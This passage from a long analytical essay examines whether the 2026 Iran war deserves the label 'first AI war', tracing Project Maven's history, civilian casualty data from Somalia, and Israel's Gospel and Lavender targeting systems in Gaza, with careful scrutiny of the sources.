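The killing of Khamenei on the first morning became the war's most famous example of AI speed. Craig Jones, a Newcastle University lecturer who studies the role of lawyers in targeting, said in Fortune (2026) on 3 March that the opening strikes would have been "impossible, or almost impossible" to carry out in that way without AI. Two weeks later Jones and Kinsella (2026), in *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military ‘kill chains’*, quoted an unnamed former Mossad agent on the strikes that killed Khamenei: "Sixty seconds – that's all it took." Their next paragraph began with the speed AI brings to war, so a reader could easily take the quotation as an example of it.

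As quoted, the agent doesn't mention AI or say when the sixty seconds began. On the same day, Modern Diplomacy reported that the strike took sixty seconds "from decision to action". That can't be right, because Al-Monitor (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that the missiles hit the compound two hours and five minutes after the Israeli jets took off.

World Policy Conference's *How AI speeds “kill chain” in US attacks on Iran* gives a rival figure of 11 minutes and 23 seconds from acquiring the target to completing the strike, quoting the Al Habtoor Research Centre, a think tank linked to the United Arab Emirates. This is also impossible unless the clock started when the jets were already well on their way. No official account of the strike includes a timing this precise, although the 23 seconds make the figure look measured.

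The sixty seconds probably refer to the explosions. Israel Hayom's *New details emerge on Israel's operation to kill Khamenei* (2026), based on Israeli military intelligence sources, says that 40 precision munitions killed 40 senior officials at three places in 40 seconds. The three matching forties suggest some rounding, and CTech, summarising the Financial Times, reports up to 30 munitions. But a volley of missiles could plausibly land within a minute. This requires planners to coordinate the launches, which air forces could do long before they had machine learning.

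Finding Khamenei took far longer. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran’s leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform* (2026), anonymous Israeli officials say that their services had followed Khamenei's meetings with his closest advisers for much of the previous year. The group met almost every week, and planners had already decided to hit it in the opening attack. They changed the time of the attack when they learned that a meeting set for the evening of 28 February had moved to the morning. In The Nightly's *The CIA helped pinpoint a gathering of Iranian leaders. Then Israel struck*, people briefed on the operation credited good intelligence and months of preparation.

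AI seems to have been important in that preparation. Israel had recruited spies in the Iranian government and broken into street cameras, payment systems and phone networks, which produced far more data than analysts could read. The officials told the Inquirer that a new classified AI platform searched this data for clues to the leaders' movements, and they ranked the platform among the most important advances in espionage of the past decade. Raz Zimmt, a former member of Israeli military intelligence, said the data had always been available but had previously been impossible to process. The Irish Times (2026) adds that Israel used social network analysis, a mathematical method that maps who is connected to whom and so can identify the people around a leader. Mathematicians developed this method well before the present generation of AI.

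None of this work happened in seconds, and none of these accounts mentions Maven. The platform was Israeli, and the officials who praised it were describing their own services' success. They also admitted that they had been lucky. Weeks later, they still couldn't understand why Khamenei and his advisers had met above ground in central Tehran, with tunnels beneath them and a huge American force nearby.

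The Inquirer has a better example for the argument from speed, but it comes from the war of June 2025. Israel adjusted the strike that killed Amir Ali Hajizadeh, an Iranian commander, as he moved from an office to a nearby apartment. Officials said that Israel had redirected missiles in mid-flight as their targets moved. Before that war, Israeli officials had also considered killing Khamenei and his advisers, but they set the option aside because they had agreed with Washington that Iran's nuclear programme came first.

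## The case for continuity, and Project Maven from 2017 to 2026

People who see the 2026 war as a continuation accept most of the evidence that American forces used AI heavily, but they object to the word "first". Gloria Shkurti Özdemir, who directs an AI research centre at Khazar University in Azerbaijan, finds the label catchy but inaccurate. Her essay for the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah, *The Iran case and evolution of AI in battlefield operations* (Özdemir, 2026), treats Ukraine, Gaza and Iran as stages of one development. In Ukraine, AI proved useful for processing data and identifying targets. In Gaza, it became part of the kill chain. The campaign against Iran built on both and used AI more systematically and on a larger scale. She therefore calls Iran a "new threshold" rather than a first.

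Özdemir concedes a good deal with that phrase, since a threshold separates what came before from what came after. Her view is closer than it sounds to that of the label's moderate supporters.

She attributes the progress from one stage to the next to practice, because in each war armies learn where the software helps and where it makes mistakes. She thinks this experience may soon matter more than having the best system. Her example is the operation to capture Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, in which US forces had already used Maven.

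Özdemir's three stages involve three different armies. What Israeli officers learned in Gaza does not automatically reach an American headquarters, and she doesn't trace how it might have. Some of her evidence also has little to do with AI. She writes that, as in Ukraine, the attackers disabled Iran's communications and sensors before they began bombing. But American forces did something similar in 1991, when they opened the Gulf War by destroying Iraqi radars.

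### Faster kill chains before AI

Jones and Kinsella begin much earlier, with the Second World War. They write that it could then take weeks or months to get from aerial photographs to a finished target folder, and that the US military has worked to shorten that time ever since. In 1991 Iraqi crews fired Scud missiles from mobile launchers and drove away, so a launcher could be miles off by the time American radar had located it. The armed Predator drone solved part of this problem, because the aircraft that watched a target could also attack it. In November 2002 the CIA used one to kill al-Qaeda's leader in Yemen. But the drones recorded more video than anyone could watch, and by 2010 the US Air Force was worried about "swimming in sensors and drowning in data".

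This history explains why the Pentagon wanted something like Maven, but it can't show that AI was no bigger a change than earlier technologies. The Predator also served an old purpose, yet it changed much about how the United States used force.

The US military had also tried to automate the search for targets long before machine learning could help. *Kill Chain* (Baker, 2026), an essay on the bureaucracy of targeting, describes Operation Igloo White, a programme of the late 1960s that cost about a billion dollars a year. American forces scattered 20,000 sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, North Vietnam's jungle supply route to its troops in the south. The sensors picked up sounds and vibrations and sent signals to aircraft overhead, which relayed them to IBM computers at an airbase in Thailand. The computers predicted where a convoy would be, and controllers sent aircraft to bomb that spot.

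The sensors could detect vibrations but couldn't distinguish a truck from an ox cart. Once the North Vietnamese understood this, they played recordings of truck engines and drove animals past the sensors. They also hung buckets of urine in trees to fool the chemical detectors. The US Air Force claimed 46,000 trucks destroyed or damaged over the campaign. When reconnaissance flights failed to find the wrecks, Air Force personnel joked about a "Great Laotian Truck Eater". The CIA worked out that the claims for a single year exceeded the number of trucks thought to exist in all of North Vietnam.

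Few people would call Igloo White an AI system, because its computers did not learn from data. It is still a useful precedent because it failed at both ends of the kill chain. Its sensors registered trucks that weren't there, and assessors then counted them as destroyed. Baker's argument that every American attempt to speed up the chain has failed in the same way is too sweeping. Nobody at the Thai airbase could see what had set off a sensor, whereas an analyst using Maven can look at the video under the yellow box. The parallel with Iran is closer at the assessment step. CENTCOM's count of 13,000 targets also comes from the force that did the bombing, and it doesn't measure how much those strikes weakened Iran.

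Baker's other precedent is the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Marc Garlasco, who ran the Pentagon's high-value targeting, recommended 50 strikes on Iraqi leaders, in what Baker calls the fastest American targeting cycle to that point. The bombs were accurate, but none killed its target, because the intelligence was wrong. The attack that killed Khamenei differed mainly in that Israel had spent a year watching him.

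Chatham House describes the recent spread of military AI as "creeping", which suggests that no particular war marks the change. Its examples go well beyond bombing. NATO bought its own version of the Maven Smart System in 2025, and armed forces also use AI to run training simulations, schedule supplies and spot equipment that needs repair. If AI spread through many purchases and small changes of routine, then the war people call the first AI war is probably just the first in which outsiders noticed the technology.

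### The first algorithms, in Somalia

Maven allows a better test of the argument because it is one programme run by one military. Most of its public history comes from Katrina Manson's book. Kraus (2026), reviewing the book in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, writes that journalists have been unable to obtain records through freedom-of-information requests since soon after 2018, and that the budget is classified. Kraus also warns that the people who ran Maven may sometimes have given Manson a curated version of events.

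Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven from 2017 until late 2021, had long been frustrated with the military's software. In Afghanistan soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, he kept the names of al-Qaeda targets in Excel tables and drew the connections between them in PowerPoint. In 2011 he helped bring in Palantir's data platform, which had 250 users within eight weeks. When analysts combined their records in it, they discovered that American forces had raided one location at least 20 times. They didn't need AI to discover this, because the records were now in one place. Some of what officials now credit to AI in Maven probably also comes from combining records.

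AI came later. One of Cukor's colleagues paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone footage, and the model could put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared. This modest demonstration impressed Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary. In a memo of 26 April 2017, he set up the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, better known as Project Maven.

Project Maven was publicly about sorting drone video, and officials said at the time that it had nothing to do with targeting. Manson is confident that targeting was the intention. She told Hendrix (2026), in the interview *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that Work had always had more in mind. He spoke of "autonomy at rest", meaning software that identifies targets and matches them with weapons, and "autonomy on the move", meaning robots and drones. If Manson is right, the system that US forces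 used against Iran was close to the 2017 plan. However, people who look back on a success may remember a clearer plan than they had.

Work wanted algorithms in the field by the end of 2017. That December, the team took them to Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia from which US special forces were fighting the armed group al-Shabaab. The team knew a commander there, and Manson told Hendrix that a failure in Somalia would not "ruffle so many feathers". The algorithms failed at first. They assessed each frame of video separately, so the label on a truck might appear in one frame and vanish in the next, and the flickering distracted the analysts. They also marked far too many objects. The special operators soon disconnected the software.

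Maven then sent someone who understood drone video to work beside the analysts. They tested details such as whether to mark a person with a box or a coloured blob, since a blob could hide a weapon on the person's shoulder. The breakthrough came during a live raid, when an algorithm detected somebody hiding in bushes whom no human screener had seen. Even after that, more than half the detections were wrong. Manson told Hendrix that the technology remained "extremely shonky" for years.

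Maven reached Iraq and Syria in the same month as Somalia, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, which records civilian casualties. During 2018 Maven spread to more than 60 sites, at least eight of them in Afghanistan. American forces therefore had some kind of AI in their war zones for eight years before they attacked Iran, though for much of that time it didn't work well.

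### From Google to Palantir

Google supplied some of the early computer-vision algorithms, and Cukor hoped the company would also build him a display, a kind of Google Earth for war. In 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter of protest, and the company decided not to renew the contract. It also promised not to use AI for weapons or surveillance, but dropped that promise less than seven years later. Google's algorithms stayed in use in Afghanistan until the contract ran out in 2019. Another company then maintained them until early 2020, when Apple bought that company and stopped the work. Maven lost an important supplier because of the protest, but the programme continued.

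Baker writes that Palantir took over the contract. In Manson's more precise account, Cukor asked Palantir to build the display, and the company hesitated because it wanted to analyse data, not just make a user interface. It then agreed and spent about six months building a pilot in competition with other firms. That pilot became the Maven Smart System. The 18th Airborne Corps began testing it for targeting in 2020 and used it to pass targets to Ukraine from 2022. Michael Kurilla, the general who began the 2020 tests and one of Maven's earliest supporters, commanded CENTCOM from 2022 to 2025, before it ran the Iran campaign.

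Between 2018 and 2022, Maven changed from a tool for labeling drone video into a platform that a military staff could use to prepare an attack. No published account of the Iran war describes as large a change in the system.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, is the most enthusiastic advocate for Maven's role in the war, but his description of it fits the continuity argument. According to Baker, he calls the platform an "abstraction layer", a programmer's term for software that hides the complicated systems beneath it. Such a layer makes existing systems easier to use together.

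### The raid at Barisha

Manson's 2026 book first revealed an early use of Maven in combat. In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it.

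Shabibi combines this account with one that Barakat, a Syrian farm worker, had given to the American broadcaster NPR. Two friends were driving Barakat home from an olive press, about 300 metres from the raid, when helicopters attacked. The attack killed both friends, and Barakat lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim that it had harmed civilians and never released the results of a second review.

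If Shabibi has matched the two accounts correctly, the algorithm correctly detected a vehicle. A computer-vision model of that sort could not determine whether the men inside were fighters or farm workers, so a person had to judge that within moments. Without Maven, the commander might never have known about the vehicle. Better detection can therefore put more civilians in danger unless its users also get better at telling civilians from fighters.

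### What happened in Somalia after Maven arrived

Shabibi mainly asks whether the arrival of Maven reduced civilian harm, as its supporters say AI does. The Intercept published a version of the investigation on the same day under the title *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). Shabibi used Airwars' record of alleged US strikes in Somalia since 2007 to compare the two years before December 2017 with the two years after. The first, second and last rows of the table come from a summary of the Intercept version, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). The third row is a simple division.

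| Somalia | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, but much of the rise came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The extra strikes account for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher death rate accounts for the other 19. With numbers this small, one or two very deadly strikes could explain the whole difference in the rate.

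Maven may have contributed to the number of strikes, since finding more targets faster was one of its aims. But shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, US forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers further down the chain of command approve strikes. The military also made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike, even without Maven.

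The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and the Intercept version concedes that it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role across enough cases. And if Kraus is right that the special operators in Somalia disconnected Maven soon after it arrived, the "after" period includes some time when they weren't using it.

The casualty figures also depend on local reports. *US Forces in Somalia*, an archived Airwars summary, estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths from incidents that US forces have confirmed or that at least two credible sources reported. US forces had admitted five. The two minimum figures in the new study total 104 for only four years, so it probably includes some incidents with weaker evidence. That matters less for a comparison over time if local reporting was about equally thorough in both periods.

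The study therefore can't show that Maven killed more civilians, and Shabibi doesn't claim that it did. He found no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, which challenges some more confident claims. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is "critical" to protecting civilians in war. Kraus quotes a member of the Maven team who wrote that ten Afghan civilians killed by a US drone strike in Kabul in 2021 would have lived if the resistance at Google had not delayed the project. He may be right about that strike, but nobody has published figures from any war to support the general claim that Maven protects civilians.

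A similar study of the present system would be harder. DeCamp (2026) reports in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* that in 2025 US Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm. Local reports are now almost the only source on whether a much improved Maven has made any difference in Somalia.

### The 85 strikes of February 2024

The February 2024 strikes in Iraq and Syria are the best-documented American precedent for Iran. US forces hit more than 85 targets in one night, after a drone attack on an American base in Jordan. Later that month Schuyler Moore, CENTCOM's chief technology officer, said that machine learning had helped identify targets. "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats," she told Bloomberg. According to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?*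 (2026), she was the first American official to say publicly that machine learning had helped identify targets for particular strikes.

One of the strikes hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. In late 2024 the US military accepted that two civilians had "more likely than not" died in the operation, according to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, a repost of an article from The Independent. Airwars reports that the military admitted one death after a later review. The Pentagon sent al-Rawi's brother a letter of condolence in January 2025, but he says the family received no compensation.

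When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had played a part in al-Rawi's death, a military spokesperson said an internal investigation had found no indication of AI at any point in the targeting. But the spokesperson also said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those Moore had described, which conflicts with the first answer. The second answer is easier to believe. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm, and they cover whether civilians died, not the technology that helped select the target.

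The answer is in tension with what Maven's supporters told Manson, which was that the platform could improve accountability because it tags every piece of data, so an investigator can trace a decision back to its sources. Record-keeping may have improved since 2024. Airwars reports that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over much of Maven, has since created a standard notice to attach to intelligence products made with AI. If those notices are kept in the target files, the Pentagon should be able to tell which strikes in Iran relied on such products.

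The case also shows that claims of a "first" are unreliable in such a secretive field. In March 2026 Airwars presented al-Rawi, killed in 2024, as apparently the first civilian whom the US had officially accepted killing in an AI-assisted strike. By November, Shabibi was writing about two deaths at Barisha in 2019. The two accounts don't conflict, because the military never accepted the Barisha claim, but within a few months the date of the earliest known case had moved back by more than four years.

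### When a change of scale becomes a change of kind

Özdemir and Kraus both write that US forces used Maven in the Venezuelan operation of January 2026, though Kraus says only "reportedly", and neither explains what the software did. Özdemir sees the operation as a field test that prepared the way for Iran. US forces had little time to rebuild anything in the two months between the operation and the Iran war, so they probably fought Iran with much the same system. The Venezuelan operation is therefore good evidence that Maven was not new in February, but it does little to show that US forces learned from one war to the next.

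Supporters of the "first AI war" label can accept this history and still argue that a large enough increase in the scale of AI use makes a war different in kind. Manson told Hendrix that the US was using Maven in combat at a "never before seen scale".

The 150-fold gap between CENTCOM's total for Iran and the targets of February 2024 compares 38 days with a single night, so it supports her less than it seems to. The Iran campaign averaged roughly 340 targets a day, four times the 85 of February 2024, and even the thousand targets of the first 24 hours were only about twelve times as many. The average daily load was therefore not so far beyond what the same headquarters had handled two years earlier. The campaign's length was the bigger change, because a staff can prepare 85 targets over several days and then rest, whereas this one had to keep finding, checking and approving targets for more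 than five weeks.

To give the reply substance, its supporters need to name something that the larger scale changed, and the most obvious candidate is human review. If CENTCOM had four times as many targets a day and four times as many reviewers, each target could have received as much attention as before. If the number of reviewers stayed the same, they had less time to examine each target before approving it, even though the rules and the software had not changed. The Pentagon hasn't published the number of reviewers for either operation.

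A second candidate is the division of labour between people and software. Manson told Hendrix that people had taken part at six points in the decision process she studied. With the Maven Smart System, computers replaced them at three of those points, and a person moved into a supervisory role at one. This seems like a real change of kind, but her reporting dates from 2023 and 2024, so it supports a turning point earlier than the Iran war.

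The third is dependence. In Somalia, the special operators could unplug Maven and carry on with their work, which suggests that it was still an accessory. If CENTCOM could have done the same in March 2026 and struck nearly as many targets, Iran was a bigger version of the earlier wars. If the campaign would have slowed to a fraction of its pace, the US had begun to fight in a way it could not have managed without the software. An outage would be the closest thing to an experiment. Targets prepared in advance would hide the effect for the first few days, so the best measure would be the number of new targets that staffs approved while the system was down.

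## Israel's AI target generation in Gaza

Israel built its own targeting software, partly because its commanders kept running out of targets. They ran out in Lebanon in 2006, according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site summarising The Economist. In +972 Magazine's November 2023 investigation, *‘A mass assassination factory’*, intelligence officers describe the same problem in Gaza. They say the air force had nothing of military value left to hit after three weeks of bombing in 2014 and after ten days in 2021.

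The next war had no such limit. The Israeli army says it attacked 15,000 targets in Gaza in the 35 days after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, compared with 1,500 in the whole 2021 operation. Three AI systems, called Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy?, help to explain the difference, but so does a change in whom the army was willing to bomb.

### What each system does

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, finds places to attack. The most detailed account is a Washington Post investigation, republished by the NZ Herald, based on interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. Gospel combines the results of hundreds of algorithms that search intercepted messages, satellite images and social networks. One algorithm learned to recognise a fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging when it buried a rocket. A former officer said such tools did a week's work in 30 minutes.

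Gospel gives an analyst the coordinates of a suspected tunnel, rocket or other military site. The analyst vets the recommendation, and a senior officer adds it to the target bank, the army's list of places ready for attack. Analysts could look up the information behind a prediction, but the reports to senior commanders did not distinguish an algorithm's findings from a person's. Gospel also recommended the homes of suspected militants, so many of the buildings it identified became targets because of who lived there.

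Lavender gives almost everyone in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), by the journalist Yuval Abraham, first revealed the system. Engineers trained it on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it searches surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents for similar patterns. Sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant raises the rating, as does changing phones or addresses often, though many people do both in wartime for ordinary reasons.

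Officers set the rating at which someone becomes a potential target. If the threshold is 85, a man who scores 83 isn't on the list, but lowering it to 80 adds him even though nothing about him has changed. A senior officer whom +972 calls B. said officers lowered the threshold on days without enough targets because his superiors kept shouting for more.

The Where's Daddy? system tracks people on the list and alerts an officer when one of them enters his family's home. The officer then marks the house for bombing. People still choose whom to track, but fairly junior officers could make that choice. One said he had added about 1,200 names on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

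An alert can also go out of date. In Abraham's article, which Green Social Thought reposted in full, an officer recalls a target who was at home at eight in the evening. The air force bombed the building at three in the morning, after the man had moved elsewhere with his family. Two other families with children were still in the building.

Other software estimated how many civilians a strike would kill. It took the number of people who lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that had supposedly fled. If half had fled, a house with ten prewar residents counted as five people, even if three displaced families had just moved in. A soldier described to the Washington Post a similar method that counted the mobile phones connecting to a nearby tower, which missed young children and anyone whose phone battery was flat. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four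 of the army's digital tools and found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

Much less is public about Alchemist and Depth of Wisdom, two other programs associated with the 2021 operation. The Washington Post names both without describing them. Their existence shows that the army already had several AI tools by then, but it isn't enough to determine whether any particular use of AI in 2026 was new.

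### The reported figures and the army's denials

Most of the figures that people quote about AI in Gaza come from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to +972 Magazine. The Guardian reported them on the same day in *‘The machine did it coldly’* (McKernan and Davies, 2024). But +972 had shared the officers' accounts with the newspaper (Fortune, 2024), so the two reports are not independent.

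| Figure | What it describes | Who gave it | The army's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37,000 people | Lavender's list at its longest | Four of the six officers | It is not a list of confirmed militants eligible for attack |
| 10% errors | A sample of Lavender's results | The officers | No AI system identifies militants or predicts who is one |
| 20 seconds | A check of one name from Lavender | B. | Analysts must examine every target independently |
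| 15 or 20 civilian deaths | The limit for killing one junior militant | Two officers, who gave different numbers | Commanders assess each strike individually |
| 100 new targets a day | Output of the army's AI targeting centre in 2021 | Aviv Kochavi, the former chief of staff | The army makes this claim itself |

The IDF told The Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. That is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by Colonel Yoav of the IDF's Unit 8200, who described a system that found "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He said his unit ranked the results, set a threshold and had first used the system in May 2021. The Washington Post's sources also described Lavender's scores.

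The statement about analysts is harder to refute, because it is about what the army's directives require, whereas the officers described what they did. B. said that for junior suspects he checked only that the target was a man, often by listening to his voice. The Washington Post heard similar accounts from others. Before the war, the army required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to support a prediction from Lavender. It reduced this to one when the war began, and some soldiers used none.

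But the Washington Post also reports that vetting a recommendation from Gospel or Lavender could take from three minutes to five hours, so B.'s 20 seconds can't describe every review. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) nevertheless applies this one officer's figure to analysts in general, writing that they spent "an average of twenty seconds" on each recommendation.

The error rate has also been misreported. Özdemir attributes it to Gospel, but the officers were talking about Lavender and gave no error rate for Gospel. The distinction matters because Lavender can wrongly mark a man as a member of an armed group, whereas Gospel might mistake a farmer's ditch for a buried launcher.

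Kochavi's claim of 100 targets a day deserves as much suspicion as the officers' claims. At that rate, the army would have produced 1,100 targets in 11 days, but Colonel Yoav credited the new methods with only 200. The Washington Post, citing a talk by a Unit 8200 commander, gives a third figure of 450 targets hit with the help of data science. These numbers could all be right if the army switched the system on late or counted different things. Kochavi also strongly supported the technology and had good reason to choose the most impressive number.

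RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but adds that nobody can fully check the reported claims unless the army opens its systems. The officers' testimony is still good evidence, because six people with first-hand experience agreed on the main points, some of them defended the practice, and another newspaper's sources later confirmed much of it.

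### What the error rate would mean for 37,000 names

A 10% error rate would mean that Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 of 37,000 people as militants, but that figure is only a rough estimate. Intelligence staff estimated the error rate about two weeks into the war by checking a random sample of several hundred names by hand. If they checked 300, chance alone could put the true rate anywhere from about 7% to 13%, or between 2,400 and 5,000 people.

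The 10% error rate also applies only to the threshold in use at the time of the sample. B. said that the list peaked at 37,000 names and that its length changed constantly with the definition of a Hamas operative. A broader definition added police officers and civil defence workers. Since lowering the threshold adds the least certain names, the longest list probably had an error rate above 10%.

Lavender marked 37,000 people as suspected members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza. If that estimate was right, at least 7,000 of the people marked, or 19%, were not in Hamas. Some or all of them could have belonged to Islamic Jihad, and any others were marked by mistake.

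Even an exact count of people wrongly marked would not show how many were wrongly killed, because the army didn't bomb everyone on the list and some targets were out when the bombs fell. One officer spoke of "another 36,000 waiting". Another, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, but others said the army began to rely on Lavender at about that point, so the officers disagree on how long the bombing lasted. After strikes on junior suspects, the army no longer checked who had died, so it may not know how many people were wrongly killed either.

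The error rate also leaves out most of the people at risk. Suppose the army bombed 100 homes because of Lavender, each with the marked man and ten other people inside, and everyone died. At a 10% error rate, ten of the marked men were not militants. The error rate doesn't include the other 1,000 dead. If Lavender had made no errors, the ten men and the 100 people in their homes would have been spared, but the 900 people who were with the militants in the other 90 homes would still have died.

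### Software and the decision to bomb homes

Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI helped Israel to kill more Palestinians than ever before by producing targets at great speed and by making mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. If every house comes with a name, a score and an estimate of civilian deaths, each strike can look properly considered even when nobody has spent a minute reviewing it.

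But the army changed its policy before it began relying on Lavender. In earlier wars it had bombed only senior commanders in their homes. After 7 October it decided that every member of Hamas's military wing could be a target at home, whatever his rank. A list of a few dozen names grew to tens of thousands, too many for officers to investigate one by one. Commanders also decided how many civilians they were willing to kill. B. said the limit for a junior militant fell from 15 to five after the first week and later rose again, while the software remained the same.

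The early bombing also limits how much of the campaign can be attributed to Lavender. In the first five days, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets were what the army calls "power targets", mostly high-rises and public buildings. Officers who had worked on such targets said the aim was to shock civilians and so put pressure on Hamas. The army didn't need machine learning to find buildings like these. According to the Washington Post, it began the war with a target bank compiled over years, and turned to Gospel for hundreds more targets when that ran low.

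Still, the policy would have been hard to carry out without the software. B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war and didn't know who they were. According to Hvylya's summary, an Israeli source told The Economist that AI can help a good intelligence officer reduce collateral damage, but will also help an officer who mainly wants more targets and cares less about who gets hurt.

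### Why Iran was a different problem

Gaza suited these systems unusually well because it is small and besieged, and Israel had watched it for years with drones, sensors and intercepted calls. Iran has roughly 40 times as many people and more than 4,000 times the area, and is about a thousand kilometres from Israel at its nearest point. Software trained on Palestinian phone habits and Arabic messages would need new data to do the same work in Iran. An audit found that even in Gaza, some of the army's tools misunderstood Arabic slang. Hamas members used the word for watermelon to mean a bomb, and the software couldn't tell whether they meant a bomb or the fruit.

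Israel's targets in Iran were also different. In Gaza, Israel used Lavender to estimate which of many little-known men belonged to an armed group. Most of its targets in Iran were military sites such as missile stores, launchers and headquarters, and a system that scores people is of little use for such targets. Israel also set out to kill generals and ministers in Iran, but it already knew their names. It needed to know where they would be, which is closer to what Where's Daddy? was used for in Gaza.

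Israel also had much more time to prepare. The Economist's *Intelligence software led to military targeting machines* reports that Israeli planners astonished the Americans by arriving with thousands of Iranian targets and the munitions needed for each. Ynet's *This is how the IDF's 'target bank' was built for Iran* reports that hundreds of intelligence staff built the list in teams, each responsible for one kind of target, such as missile stockpiles or senior officials. They enlarged it by hundreds of per cent after the June 2025 war. By 8 March 2026, eight days into the fighting, Israel had also struck dozens of targets that nobody had listed beforehand.

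Ynet's source doesn't mention AI, although software may well have helped the teams. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* says that Israel prepares targets before a conflict and uses AI-enabled databases to track and update thousands of them. Israel, then, mostly struck deliberate targets in Iran, whereas in Gaza the army relied on AI to find more targets after its prepared list ran low.

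### Did Israel use the Gaza systems against Iran?

Israel used AI to help choose targets in June 2025, according to an anonymous intelligence officer who took part in selecting people and sites. Arab News' *How Israel used spies, smuggled drones and AI* (2025), an Associated Press report, quotes the officer, who said that AI had helped Israelis sift through large amounts of data since October 2024. He had to compile a list of Iranian generals, with details of where they worked and spent their free time. He named no system, and other officials gave spies much of the credit.

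Official accounts of the 2026 war are vaguer about targeting. In CTech's *From drones to warnings*, a senior Israeli officer lists mission planning, drone detection and more accurate alerts for civilians among the army's uses of AI. All Israel News goes further and reports that "AI-driven data processes" supported strikes on Iran's Revolutionary Guards and the Basij, a militia under their command. This could mean choosing targets or sending files about them to the right squadrons.

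The best evidence that Israel used AI in targeting remains the anonymous officials' account of the platform that helped find Khamenei. But they called the platform new, which makes it less likely to be one of the Gaza systems under another name. Omer Benjakob, a reporter for the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, said more cautiously that Israel had used, "or very likely used", advanced data processing that an ordinary person would call AI (Michigan Public, 2026).

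Several writers say that Israel used its Gaza systems against Iran, but none cites a witness or a document. Ynet's *The first AI war?* (2026) says that Israel used Gospel and Lavender there "according to foreign reports". Israeli journalists often use that phrase because of military censorship, so the writer may have known more than he could print. BISI's *Iran conflict as a testing ground for AI warfare systems* says that Israel "reportedly" used both to study the movements of Iran's leaders. In a 3 March social media post reproduced by Common Dreams, Jacob Ward wrote that "those same systems are running over Iran". Özdemir writes, without citing a source, that all three systems "came to the fore" there.

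NoonPost notes more cautiously that reports had not confirmed whether Israel used AI directly in its strikes on Iran. The claim that it used Gospel or Lavender is therefore an inference. The inference is reasonable for Gospel, because the same intelligence directorate prepared the targets and engineers can add new algorithms to the many that Gospel combines. It is much weaker for Lavender, which the army used mainly to pick out low-ranking men in a population under close surveillance. No published evidence shows that Israel scored ordinary Iranians and bombed them at home.

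### What Gaza already had

If AI's importance in choosing targets makes a war an AI war, the war in Gaza fits that description better than the Iran war. The evidence is also better, because officers who used Lavender have described how they set its threshold and how little they sometimes checked its output, while nobody has given a comparable account of Maven in Iran. Concerns about automation bias also predate 2026. In Gaza the reduced checking was partly deliberate, since the army had tested a sample and accepted the errors.

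The Iran war was not the first in which an army using AI struck thousands of targets. The Israeli army's figure of 15,000 targets in 35 days in Gaza comes to about 430 a day, more than the American average of roughly 340 in Iran. The comparison can't show whose software was better, because the armies may count targets differently and Israeli jets reach Gaza within minutes.

Even the ambition to speed up human approval was several years old. In 2021, Yossi Sariel, who commanded Unit 8200 until after the October 2023 attack, published a book under a pen name that complained of a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets.

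In Gaza, unlike in Iran, the United States was not running the campaign, and Israel was fighting armed groups in a territory it already dominated, not a large state with air defences and long-range missiles. The Gaza campaign also does not meet Widjajanto's test that AI be used at every step. The American software that Klare describes could help to assess damage, but after bombing a junior militant's house in Gaza, Israeli officers learned from the air force whether the building had blown up, then moved on to the next house.

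## Ukraine and weapons that guide themselves

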